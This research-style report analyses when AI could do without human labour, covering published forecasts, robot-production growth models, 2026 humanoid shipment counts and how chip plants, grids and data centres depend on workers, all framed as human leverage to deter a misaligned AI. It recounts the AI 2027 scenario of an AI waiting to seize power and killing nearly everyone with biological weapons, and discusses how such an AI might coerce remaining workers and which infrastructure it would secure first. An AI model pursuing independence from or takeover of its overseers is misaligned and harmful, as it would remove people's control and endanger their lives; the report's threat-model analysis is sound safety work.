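Cotra's median forecast for production parity is mid 2032, while in the conversation with Lee she described her forecast for self-sufficient AI as 50% within ten years. The two forecasts can differ because parity doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. Suppose that people and AIs together make enough chips each year to equal half the existing stock, and that a tenth of the stock wears out each year. If losing the AIs would cut production by 97% and losing the people would cut it by 95%, that counts as parity. But without people, the remaining 5% of production would replace only 2.5% of the stock each year, so the AI population would shrink.

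Cotra's median dates for research parity and production parity are two and a half years apart, but Greenblatt warns that the gap between two medians usually overstates the wait. For example, if two delays in a row are each equally likely to last 1, 2 or 9 years, each has a median of 2 years, but the median for both together is 10. Subtracting the medians gives 8 years for the second delay, when its median is only 2. Greenblatt's own medians for research parity and for an AI that outperforms top experts in every field are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years. If the same applies to the wait between research parity and production parity, people might have less time to prepare than the published dates suggest.

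### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys draw on many more people, but their questions have been different. The largest survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. Both questions were also about what would be possible, so even correct answers wouldn't tell us when companies would replace their workers.

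*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about AI's effects on the American economy. Those effects are only loosely connected to whether AI could run without human labour, because AI could greatly increase a country's output while every mine and power station still needed human workers.

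The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about when general AI will arrive, which includes a robotics test where the system must assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The forecast in February 2025 was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). That forecast is now old, and assembling a model car once is much easier than keeping a copper mine running for ten years.

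### Scenarios in which people lose their leverage

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a scenario in which people deter an AI for a while. By December 2027, a misaligned system called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup. It doesn't, because people could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Agent-5 might lose everything in a failed coup, whereas waiting a few years would barely affect its plans to colonise space.

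In the "race" ending of the scenario AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell human workers how to build factories. By the end of that year, the factories are making a million robots a month. By late 2029, everyone knows that people would lose a fight with the AIs. The AI that succeeded Agent-5 still waits until mid-2030 to make sure of winning, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

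In the story, people lose control before they lose physical power. The story describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, although they could still have shut the AI down at that point. They lose the will to do so first, as officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice and dismiss the few people who are suspicious of it. In terms of the four-part test, people can still act, but the AI can be increasingly confident that they won't.

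A story like this shows how the events could fit together, but its details are unlikely to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any specific guess will probably be wrong. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published separate numerical forecasts alongside it and has since revised its estimates in both directions. By January 2026, its newer model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model used for *AI 2027*. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and in an update later in 2026 it reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2028 for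 full automation of AI research. These revisions all concern software, so they don't show whether the million robots a month were realistic.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower scenario, in which household robots take until 2028–2030 to become as reliable and widespread as Waymo's cars were in 2025. If this scenario is closer to the truth, an AI that had fully automated its own research would still need people for most physical work, and their threat to stop working could remain a deterrent for years after AI surpassed them at research.

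The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team gives something like this a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, so the threat of refusing to work has probably lost most of its force by then.

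But the agreement deliberately preserves another threat. As 80,000 Hours reports, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the data centres might be in a third country, where the other side could destroy them without killing people. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. The threat is meant to stop governments from breaking the agreement, but it could also deter an AI, provided the AI couldn't take over the switches first.

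### Should faster AI research change the dates?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Having AI write most of the code evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. These findings seem to conflict, but the companies may differ, or the findings may rest on different measures.

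The speed-up at Anthropic has little bearing on Lee's forecast, because he already allows for very capable AI within ten years. He would need to see cheaper and more durable robots to change his mind. The speed-up matters more to Cotra's forecast, which depends on AI accelerating research. But she already expected a speed-up, so it should change her dates only if it came earlier than she expected. If research parity arrived in 2028, two years early, and the wait for production parity stayed the same, production parity would move from mid 2032 to mid 2030. The wait might well be longer, though, because the new AI would have fewer robots to control in 2028.

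Generalising from well-specified tasks is also a problem. Greenblatt found that AI could often do months of software work when the results were easy to check. It could write its own tests, notice its mistakes and keep trying. He estimated that the tasks AI could complete half the time were about 20 times longer for this sort of work than in METR's standard set. A robot repairing a turbine has fewer chances to learn this way, since each attempt is slow and a bad one may wreck the turbine. Judgement also matters more when the AI can't try again, and Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving much more slowly than general agentic skills.

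Google DeepMind's result isn't a strong reason to push the research dates back by decades either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

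So the evidence from autumn 2026 is a reason to expect the research milestones somewhat sooner, at least at Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to run mines and power stations sooner.

### How reliable are these forecasts?

The forecasters who expect early dates are not independent. Greenblatt wrote the AI 2040 Plan A scenario with Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He takes his definition of parity from Cotra, who works at METR. METR's simpler model is based on one from the AI Futures Project, which considers METR's measurements the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. These forecasters may all be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five separate teams would be.

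The forecasters have a track record, though it is mostly about software. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* reports that Cotra came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of predictions about AI in 2025. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that the questions were about benchmarks, risk categories, revenue and public opinion. Doing well on them shows good judgement about AI, but is little evidence of an ability to predict how long a robot's joints will last.

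Even on software, her errors have gone both ways. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in 2025. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reported that this task length had already reached about 12 hours, up from about 40 minutes in 2024. By then she had decided that her January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, according to Reletter's list of recent issues of her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*.

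Forecasts about robots have a worse record. Lee himself was too optimistic about delivery robots, which were simple and already worked, and that is a good reason to distrust early dates for much more complicated machines. But one person's experience with one kind of robot can't justify a figure as precise as 50 years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that most humanoid robots still can't do much useful work, so there is little commercial experience to extrapolate from.

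The forecasts support only a wide range of dates. Well-informed people think it more likely than not that AI could manage without human labour by 2036, but it would be imprudent to assume either that AI will be independent by then or that human labour will still be indispensable.

### Why self-sufficiency would not end deterrence

People could still attack an AI that no longer needed workers. Cotra's definition leaves this out because it describes a scenario in which everyone has died. If an AI could expand its infrastructure by 10% a year when left alone, but people could destroy 20% of it a year, the infrastructure would shrink even though the AI needed no human workers.

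In January, Cotra gave a 2.5% chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of 2026. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by then, in which AI systems answer to nobody and could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy them or regain control. Some self-sufficient AIs would remain under human control and have no need to resist anyone, so the two figures don't imply that one in five self-sufficient AIs would be safe from attack.

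Greenblatt's median of late 2034 comes closer to dating the end of deterrence, because it covers fighting as well as production. But an AI could contribute more to winning a war than all the people in it and still have a lot to lose from a missile strike. Production supremacy, as Cotra describes it, would be a more decisive point. She expects that by then every country will rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Threatening air strikes would do little to deter an AI if it also controlled the aircraft.

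The threat of a strike could fail before AI is self-sufficient if workers obeyed the AI. In the debate, Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them. He thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, which on his median forecast means the 2060s or earlier. The threat of a strike would then depend on whether tens of millions of people were willing to stop following the AI's instructions.

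## Growth models of robot production

How soon AI could do without human workers depends partly on how fast robots could multiply once they were good enough to replace people. That speed also affects how well threats of destruction deter an AI, because an AI that can rebuild quickly loses less from an air strike. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to estimate how fast robots could multiply.

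### Three stages of growth

Forethought expects AI to automate mental work before physical work, because mental tasks leave more data to learn from and involve fewer practical obstacles. The physical economy would then grow in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or cameras they wear, advises each of them and reorganises the factory around them. Forethought multiplies three gains: a factor of about 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to a tenfold increase in physical output. This increase happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The true gain may be smaller, since the best firms probably owe part of their lead to having the best workers, and multiplying the first two gains would then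 count some of the improvement twice.

People could still strike at this stage, and an AI would lose more output from a strike than it would today because each worker would be producing more. But the AI would have most of the expertise, so it could replace a striker with almost anyone willing to follow instructions.

In the second stage, robots replace people in factories, including the factories that make robots. Some factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole network would reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Forethought measures the speed of this stage by how long the number of robots in the world takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years, and Forethought estimates that the first doubling without human labour would take about one year.

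The third stage consists of very small machines, which could copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build. Forethought uses animals as a guide to how fast these machines could multiply. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Animals are proof that small self-copying machines are possible, but nobody knows how to make ones that could build a power station.

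### Where the one-year figure comes from

Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. One is to ask how long today's factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. The note puts American manufacturing output in 2022 at $2.6 billion, from $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be meant as trillions, since the whole American economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. The slip doesn't affect the answer, because the units cancel:

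5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

This division ignores compounding. If every new machine immediately began making more machines, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, doubling would take about 1.8 years.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and Forethought's calculation leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the total cost. Forethought thinks running the factories day and night would more than make up for the labour. It then supposes that superhuman AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This last adjustment makes the most difference and is the hardest to check, because no factory has had such managers.

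The other method is to estimate how quickly a robot could repay its own cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought imagines a robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done in each, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Two corrections lengthen the five-month doubling time. First, the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the manufacturer might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubled in one year, the manufacturer would have to recover the cost of new factories within that year, so this part of the price would rise tenfold. Second, doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, when they now take a year or two.

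Both problems are manageable if doubling takes two years. By then each robot has earned $480,000, while the factory's share of the cost has risen only fivefold. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers who may account for half of a robot's cost.

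Forethought gives this second method less weight. A further reason to do so is that the calculation is a poor guide to later doublings. The first robots might earn $240,000 a year, but the price of manual labour would fall if millions of them were competing for work.

Actual robots are already much cheaper than $100,000. According to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026), manufacturers shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 for about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 each. At that price, Forethought's imaginary robot would pay for itself in about five weeks. But many were small machines that couldn't do a manual worker's job. The largest manufacturer, the Chinese company AgiBot, shipped 5,200 robots, of which only 1,300 were full-size.

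More detailed data give a similar doubling time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder treated robots and computer chips as products that replace workers, then calculated how fast all the industries could expand together if they put their output into growth. They could double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people, doubling would take 20 months. This estimate is only partly independent of Forethought's, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its factory calculation.

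Binder expects the whole economy to start more slowly, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two.

Both models assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so neither can predict when the doubling would begin.

### Why growth might accelerate

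Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. An experience curve describes how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. Forethought collected estimates for several industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
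| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |

The estimate for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. Forethought relies on the other sectors instead and guesses that robots would need one to five doublings.

When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories and workers can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the cost of making each robot halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. In just over five years, the number of robots grows 512-fold, which would take nine years at a constant rate.

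If the growth in this calculation continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so it must reach a limit. Forethought suggests that the eventual limit is energy, since 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as a human body. Growth could slow much earlier if prices fell more slowly for factories or other equipment than for robots.

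The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots will follow a steep curve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as arguing that machines that move real loads can't keep shrinking as chips did, and that they might eventually become about four times cheaper. In Forethought's model, even a fourfold price drop would cut a one-year doubling time to three months, if everything else the robots needed became cheaper too.

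Doubling times also determine how long a strike would set an AI back. If people destroyed 90% of its robots and factories, it would need about 3.3 doublings to recover. That would take 20 years with a doubling time of six years, just over three years with a doubling time of one year, and less than a month with a doubling time of one week. An AI might accept a three-year setback if it expected to gain a great deal by attacking. Threats of destruction could therefore stop deterring it even if every missile still reached its target. These recovery times assume that a balanced mixture of equipment survives. If the strike destroyed every factory that made some essential part, recovery could take much longer.

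### Humanoid output in 2026

Analysts count humanoids more closely than any other kind of general-purpose robot, but it is still uncertain how many were shipped in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

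Chinese industry bodies give higher figures. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an alliance counted over 30,000 shipments from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a different committee put China's shipments above 40,000.

The counts differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. IDC includes wheeled robots as well as legged ones, according to IT Brief Australia, and so does the International Federation of Robotics' *Humanoid Robot Survey*. A count of only two-legged robots would be lower.

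Analysts also disagree about what counts as a shipment. The investment bank Morgan Stanley includes only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that companies build for themselves, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Some other counts would include robots that a company made for its own training centre. Tao and Zhang don't explain what the committee counted, so its figure is hard to compare with the rest.

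Output is growing very quickly on any of these counts. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) forecast that annual humanoid shipments would reach 38,000 in 2030. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that, by Counterpoint's count, manufacturers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000.

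This doesn't confirm Forethought's model, which is about robots making robots. People built these machines using existing factories and suppliers, and an industry this small can grow several-fold without straining the rest of the economy.

### What the robots do and who wants them

Most of the robots aren't doing the kind of work that keeps AI running. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or producing training data. About 19% were for services such as guiding customers. Another 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing, together about 4,000 robots.

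Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classed more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". Both can be true if "commercial" includes robots that people hire to perform at events. Growth since then has also come mainly from outside factories. According to Eastmoney, parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of it in the third quarter.

It is unclear whether demand will keep up with production. According to the headline of Li (2026), *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, mass production is outrunning proven demand. The Chinese government has told local authorities to subsidise robotics startups with land and offices, and has told banks to lend to them on favourable terms, so high output is weak evidence that the robots are worth what they cost.

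However, some companies are finding paying customers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Many of Unitree's customers are researchers and teachers, a market limited by the number of laboratories. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect a mass market for household robots within five years.

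### An extrapolation

Nobody knows how many robots an AI would need to manage without people. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee guessed that a society run by AI would still need tens of millions of human workers. If the number were 30 million, 10 million robots working around the clock might replace them, provided each did the job as well as a person. If robots were worse than people or broke down often, the AI would need many more. Lee's figure was 100 million to 1 billion robots.

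The table is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It shows how many years annual output would take to reach three levels, starting from 60,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly what Smart Analytics Global expects. The slowest growth rate, 70% a year, is about what the firm's forecast of 500,000 in 2030 implies.

| Humanoids made per year | Growing 70% a year | Doubling every year | Quadrupling every year |
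|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 million | 9.6 years | 7.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 million | 14.0 years | 10.7 years | 5.4 years |

If humanoid output doubled every year, it would reach 10 million a year in 2033 or 2034. By then manufacturers would have made about 20 million humanoids, because with steady doubling, each year's output is about equal to that of all earlier years combined.

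If output grows exponentially, the time required depends only weakly on the number of robots needed. Needing 100 times as many robots adds less than seven years if output doubles every year, and just over three if it quadruples.

The growth rate is harder to guess. Output roughly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but from a very low base. Buyers are expected to spend $1.6 billion on humanoids in 2026. At 2026 prices, 10 million humanoids a year would cost about $270 billion, which buyers would pay only if the robots did useful work.

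Forecasters expect slower growth after 2026. Doubling every year from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 would give 960,000 in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 for that year in April, and the firm raised this to more than 750,000 by October. Omdia thinks shipments could pass 1 million a year in the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). These forecasts could easily be too low again, given how badly Omdia underestimated 2026. However, even an accurate shipment forecast wouldn't show whether the robots could do useful work in a mine.

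### Hands and touch

An AI could have millions of robots and still need people if the robots were clumsy. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands as people do, however much investors spend on training them. Engineers have been building robot hands for more than 60 years, and the usual design is still two parallel fingers that open and close. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and durable enough for industry.

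Brooks thinks the training data are also inadequate. AI learned to transcribe speech from recordings that contained everything a listener needs to understand the words. Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope that robots can learn manual work from videos, but a video doesn't record how hard somebody is gripping a screw. When people teach robots by remote control instead, they get very little feedback about force or touch. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson guesses that robots trained this way are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, so demonstrations of robots folding laundry are weak evidence that they could repair a pump. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, though he has also built humanoids.

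Binder replies that skilled work doesn't require good hands. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Factories could also redesign the work so that a tool is part of the robot's arm. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

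Amputees who use hooks show that an intelligent controller can do a lot with a simple gripper. But many of them also have a second hand, and they can feel the pull of the cable that works the hook. Redesigning the work is a better solution for new factories than for old ones, where robots would have to turn valves and reach into spaces designed for human hands. Brooks gives a good reason to expect robots to replace people slowly in existing plants, but his argument doesn't rule out new plants designed for robots.

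The newest evidence from workplaces is encouraging but limited. Gasgoo reported in October 2026 that AgiBot's G2 robots were working without human help along an entire inspection line for tablet computers in Nanchang, testing audio and other functions at the factory's pace. An inspection line is a controlled setting with the same few tasks all day. Tao and Zhang report that at a trade show in August, one humanoid inspected high-voltage cabinets, and another shut a gas valve and aimed a fire extinguisher without remote control. These demonstrations covered a wider range of tasks, but exhibitors choose what to show and can rehearse it.

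Robots may also be getting better at unfamiliar tasks. Many now run on models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and developers have begun adding "world models", which predict what will happen next. Counterpoint says this lets robots attempt new tasks after few or no examples, but it doesn't report how often they succeed.

### Breakdowns and repair

The wear that concerns Lee affects whether a fleet of robots can grow, as well as what it costs. Without people, the fleet can grow only if each robot builds more than one other before it fails. If a robot needs a year to build another but lasts only six months, the fleet shrinks, however clever the AI controlling it. If each robot lasts ten years, wear hardly slows the growth.

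Short lifetimes are easy to miss while output is growing rapidly. If output doubles every year, half the robots ever made are less than a year old, so most of them could still be working even if few lasted more than two years. The problem would show up once growth slowed. A factory making 10 million robots a year can sustain a fleet of 100 million if they last ten years, but only 10 million if they last one.

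Lee accepts that an AI could tolerate frequent breakdowns if it needed only about a thousand robot bodies, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. Doing this for tens of millions would be much harder.

Companies say more about how many robots they ship than about how long the robots last. Gasgoo reports that AgiBot's shopping-guide robots in ASDA stores work more than ten hours a day, but no failure rate accompanies that figure or the reports from the Nanchang factory. Smart Analytics Global still lists reliability and accurate handling among the industry's unsolved problems.

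### Slow adoption and the last 1% of the work

Delivery robots and driverless taxis spread more slowly than their early results suggested. Lee thinks Waymo will need years to replace most taxi drivers, even though its cars now work, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay rapid growth by a few years at most, a delay that is small compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars, since they could fit into existing jobs. This comparison is more convincing for software than for robots, which somebody has to build, deliver and repair. But an AI that wanted to be independent of people might buy robots that no ordinary business would find profitable.

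Specialised machines could also do most of the work without making people unnecessary. Tao and Zhang describe wall-climbing robots that grind and inspect the welds of a large spherical tank in four days, a job that takes human workers 15 days to a month. But these robots can't do the rest of the maintenance on the site. Lee expects the same in most jobs, with people left to do the last 1% of the work.

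Binder thinks this would barely slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

This is a good answer to the claim that robots can't transform the economy, but it also means the economy could grow 20-fold and still stop if people refused to work. The threat of a strike would be weaker against an AI that didn't want to grow. If it had needed 30 million workers and robots took over 95% of the work, it would need only 1.5 million people to stay the same size, or 300,000 if robots took over 99%. It might be able to bribe or coerce that many, unless their jobs were too scattered.

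## How far chip plants, power stations and data centres still depend on people

The damage a strike could do to AI depends on which jobs in the AI production stack still need people, and on how long the machines would keep running if those people stopped work. Cotra wants someone to map the whole stack and record what people and robots do at each step. She guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but we have found no detailed count to check this against. In a conversation with her, Lee gave a similar figure but added that he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

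The chip maker TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, has more than 44,000 full-time staff, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Together they employ less than half a percent of the 30 million total. The rest would be miners, truck drivers, line workers and employees of firms that supply the suppliers. It is hard to say where to stop counting, because if miners count, the farmers who feed them probably should too. An AI that reorganised the economy around its own needs might also get by with far fewer people than support AI today.

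### Chip plants

Machines already do most of the routine work in a leading chip plant. At TSMC, an automated system carries wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) between machines, and software routes each batch. AI checks wafers for defects and equipment for signs that it is about to fail. Lee supposes that chip plants need people mainly when a machine breaks, which is why somebody with very specific knowledge has to work the night shift.

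TSMC's revenue grew by 32% in 2025, though this probably exaggerates the growth in output, because AI chips are expensive. The number of technicians grew by only 2%, to about 25,000, while the number of professionals, including engineers, grew by 10%, to almost 45,000. The company therefore seems to need expertise more than extra technicians. Many of those professionals are developing future chips, and the existing plants could run for years without them.

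Several chip makers plan to automate further. The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK hynix, which makes memory chips for AI, wants an "autonomous" plant by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, the company's head of digital transformation, said that new plants take too long to build, so existing ones have to produce more. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, Doh thinks human experience and fixed rules can no longer cope with work this complex. The plan combines AI that makes operating decisions, AI that acts physically, and a detailed simulation of the plant.

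Samsung (2026) intends to turn all its factories into "AI-driven factories" by 2030, with robots to run production lines, look after the buildings, move materials and assemble products. For its chip plants, Samsung is working with NVIDIA on a system of more than 50,000 AI processors that will, among other things, predict when equipment needs maintenance.

None of these plans commits the company to running a plant without people. An SK hynix plant could run its own production schedule, and so count as autonomous, but still need a technician whenever a pump failed. Samsung is introducing its robots gradually and gives no target for staff numbers. TSMC describes its automation as a way to make employees more productive, and it hired more than 9,200 people in 2025.

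Chip makers also depend on people who work for other companies. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports that service and upgrades for machines already in use brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. That was 26% more than the year before, while sales of new machines grew by 12%. ASML gives its customer support engineers AI that diagnoses faults, which makes them more efficient, but the AI doesn't replace faulty parts. ASML also buys from 5,100 suppliers.

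A fault at a single supplier can stop a chip plant within hours. In September 2025, the power failed at an Arizona site where Linde makes industrial gases for TSMC. According to Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*, the loss of gas shut TSMC's plant for at least a few hours and ruined thousands of wafers. The plant had its own generators, but they couldn't replace the gas supply. TSMC confirmed the power cut but not the losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*.

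Even if every delivery arrived on time, a chip plant without staff would soon stop producing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has 1,000 machines and each needs human attention about once a month. About 33 machines would stop every day, and after two weeks more than a third would be waiting for repair. Production would end well before then, because every wafer has to pass through hundreds of steps, and the line stops once all the machines for any one step have failed. A plant that is 99% automated therefore wouldn't keep 99% of its output if its staff left.

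### Power stations and the grid

Power stations differ widely in how many people they need. A large gas-fired station may have only a few dozen staff, because software controls the turbine. People still inspect and repair the turbine, and specialists come in every year or every few years to open it up and replace worn parts. The station's main weakness is its fuel supply, since most gas stations store little or no fuel on site and rely on a pipeline, which depends on wells, processing plants and compressors. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* also says that coal and gas stations need a constant supply of fuel.

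A nuclear station in the United States typically employs several hundred people. Federal rules require at least four licensed operators on site during every shift for a single running reactor, two of them senior. Each load of fuel lasts 18 to 24 months, so the reactor rarely needs deliveries. But it shuts itself down automatically when something goes wrong, and people have to find the cause before they restart it. Quartz's *What happens to Earth without humans* estimates that nuclear stations would start to fail within days of people disappearing, but it is a popular list and its figure is only a plausible guess. More hopeful guesses of weeks or months depend on the rest of the grid staying steady for that long, because a reactor usually shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid.

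Solar farms need the fewest people. Many have nobody on site on an ordinary day, and panels can last for 30 years. But most solar farms are designed to switch off when the grid fails, so that they don't electrocute repair crews or damage equipment. An AI would need different electronics, and batteries for the night, to run on solar power alone. People or a capable robot could fit these quite easily.

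The grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Software makes most of the adjustments, while control-room staff plan for faults and decide what to do when several things go wrong at once. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had about three dozen of its control-room staff live at work for weeks so that they wouldn't catch Covid-19, evidently because it didn't think it could easily replace them. AI might soon be able to do their job, but it can't yet climb a pole to fix a line after a storm. More than 100,000 people in the United States repair power lines.

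These industries are short of people. Burleigh (2026), in *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI*, reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that American power companies, grids and their suppliers will need about half a million additional workers by 2030. Many of them would presumably build new equipment, so if they refused to work, AI would grow more slowly but existing machines would keep running. The shortage increases existing workers' bargaining power, but it also gives their employers a good reason to automate.

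### Data centres

A large data centre may need only about a hundred permanent staff. Software detects when a server fails and moves its work to another, but people replace the broken parts, maintain the cooling and test the backup generators. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the think tank CSIS, quotes America's AI Action Plan, which singles out electricians and advanced heating and cooling technicians among the workers who will build, operate and maintain AI infrastructure.

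If the staff left but the power stayed on, a data centre would lose capacity gradually as servers failed, though a cooling fault could shut down a whole hall within minutes. If the grid failed, the backup generators would typically have enough diesel for one to three days.

### What would stop first

The unattended running times below are rough estimates of how long each part of the stack might keep working after its staff left, if nobody sabotaged it and the AI had no robots. They are based on fuel stocks and maintenance needs.

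| Part of the stack | What would probably stop it | Unattended running time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip plant | Missed deliveries and broken machines | Hours to days |
| Equipment suppliers | Nobody to assemble or repair machines | Production stops at once |
| Gas power station | A safety shutdown or loss of fuel | Days to weeks |
| Nuclear power station | A safety shutdown, perhaps after trouble on the grid | Days to weeks |
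| Solar farm | Loss of the grid, then failed electronics | Months to years, if it can run without the grid |
| Grid | Imbalance between supply and demand, or storm damage | Days to weeks |
| Data centre | Loss of power, then cooling faults | Weeks to months with grid power, or one to three days without |

An AI that could operate the control systems would do better than this, because it could reduce demand before the grid became unstable or restart a turbine after a false alarm. It still couldn't replace a burnt-out transformer.

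Without people, equipment suppliers and chip plants would stop first, but this would barely affect the AI for months because its existing chips would keep working. The grid might last longer, but its failure would shut down most AI within days. An AI planning to do without people therefore has to work out how to keep the power on before it works out how to make chips, even though chip plants are much harder to run.

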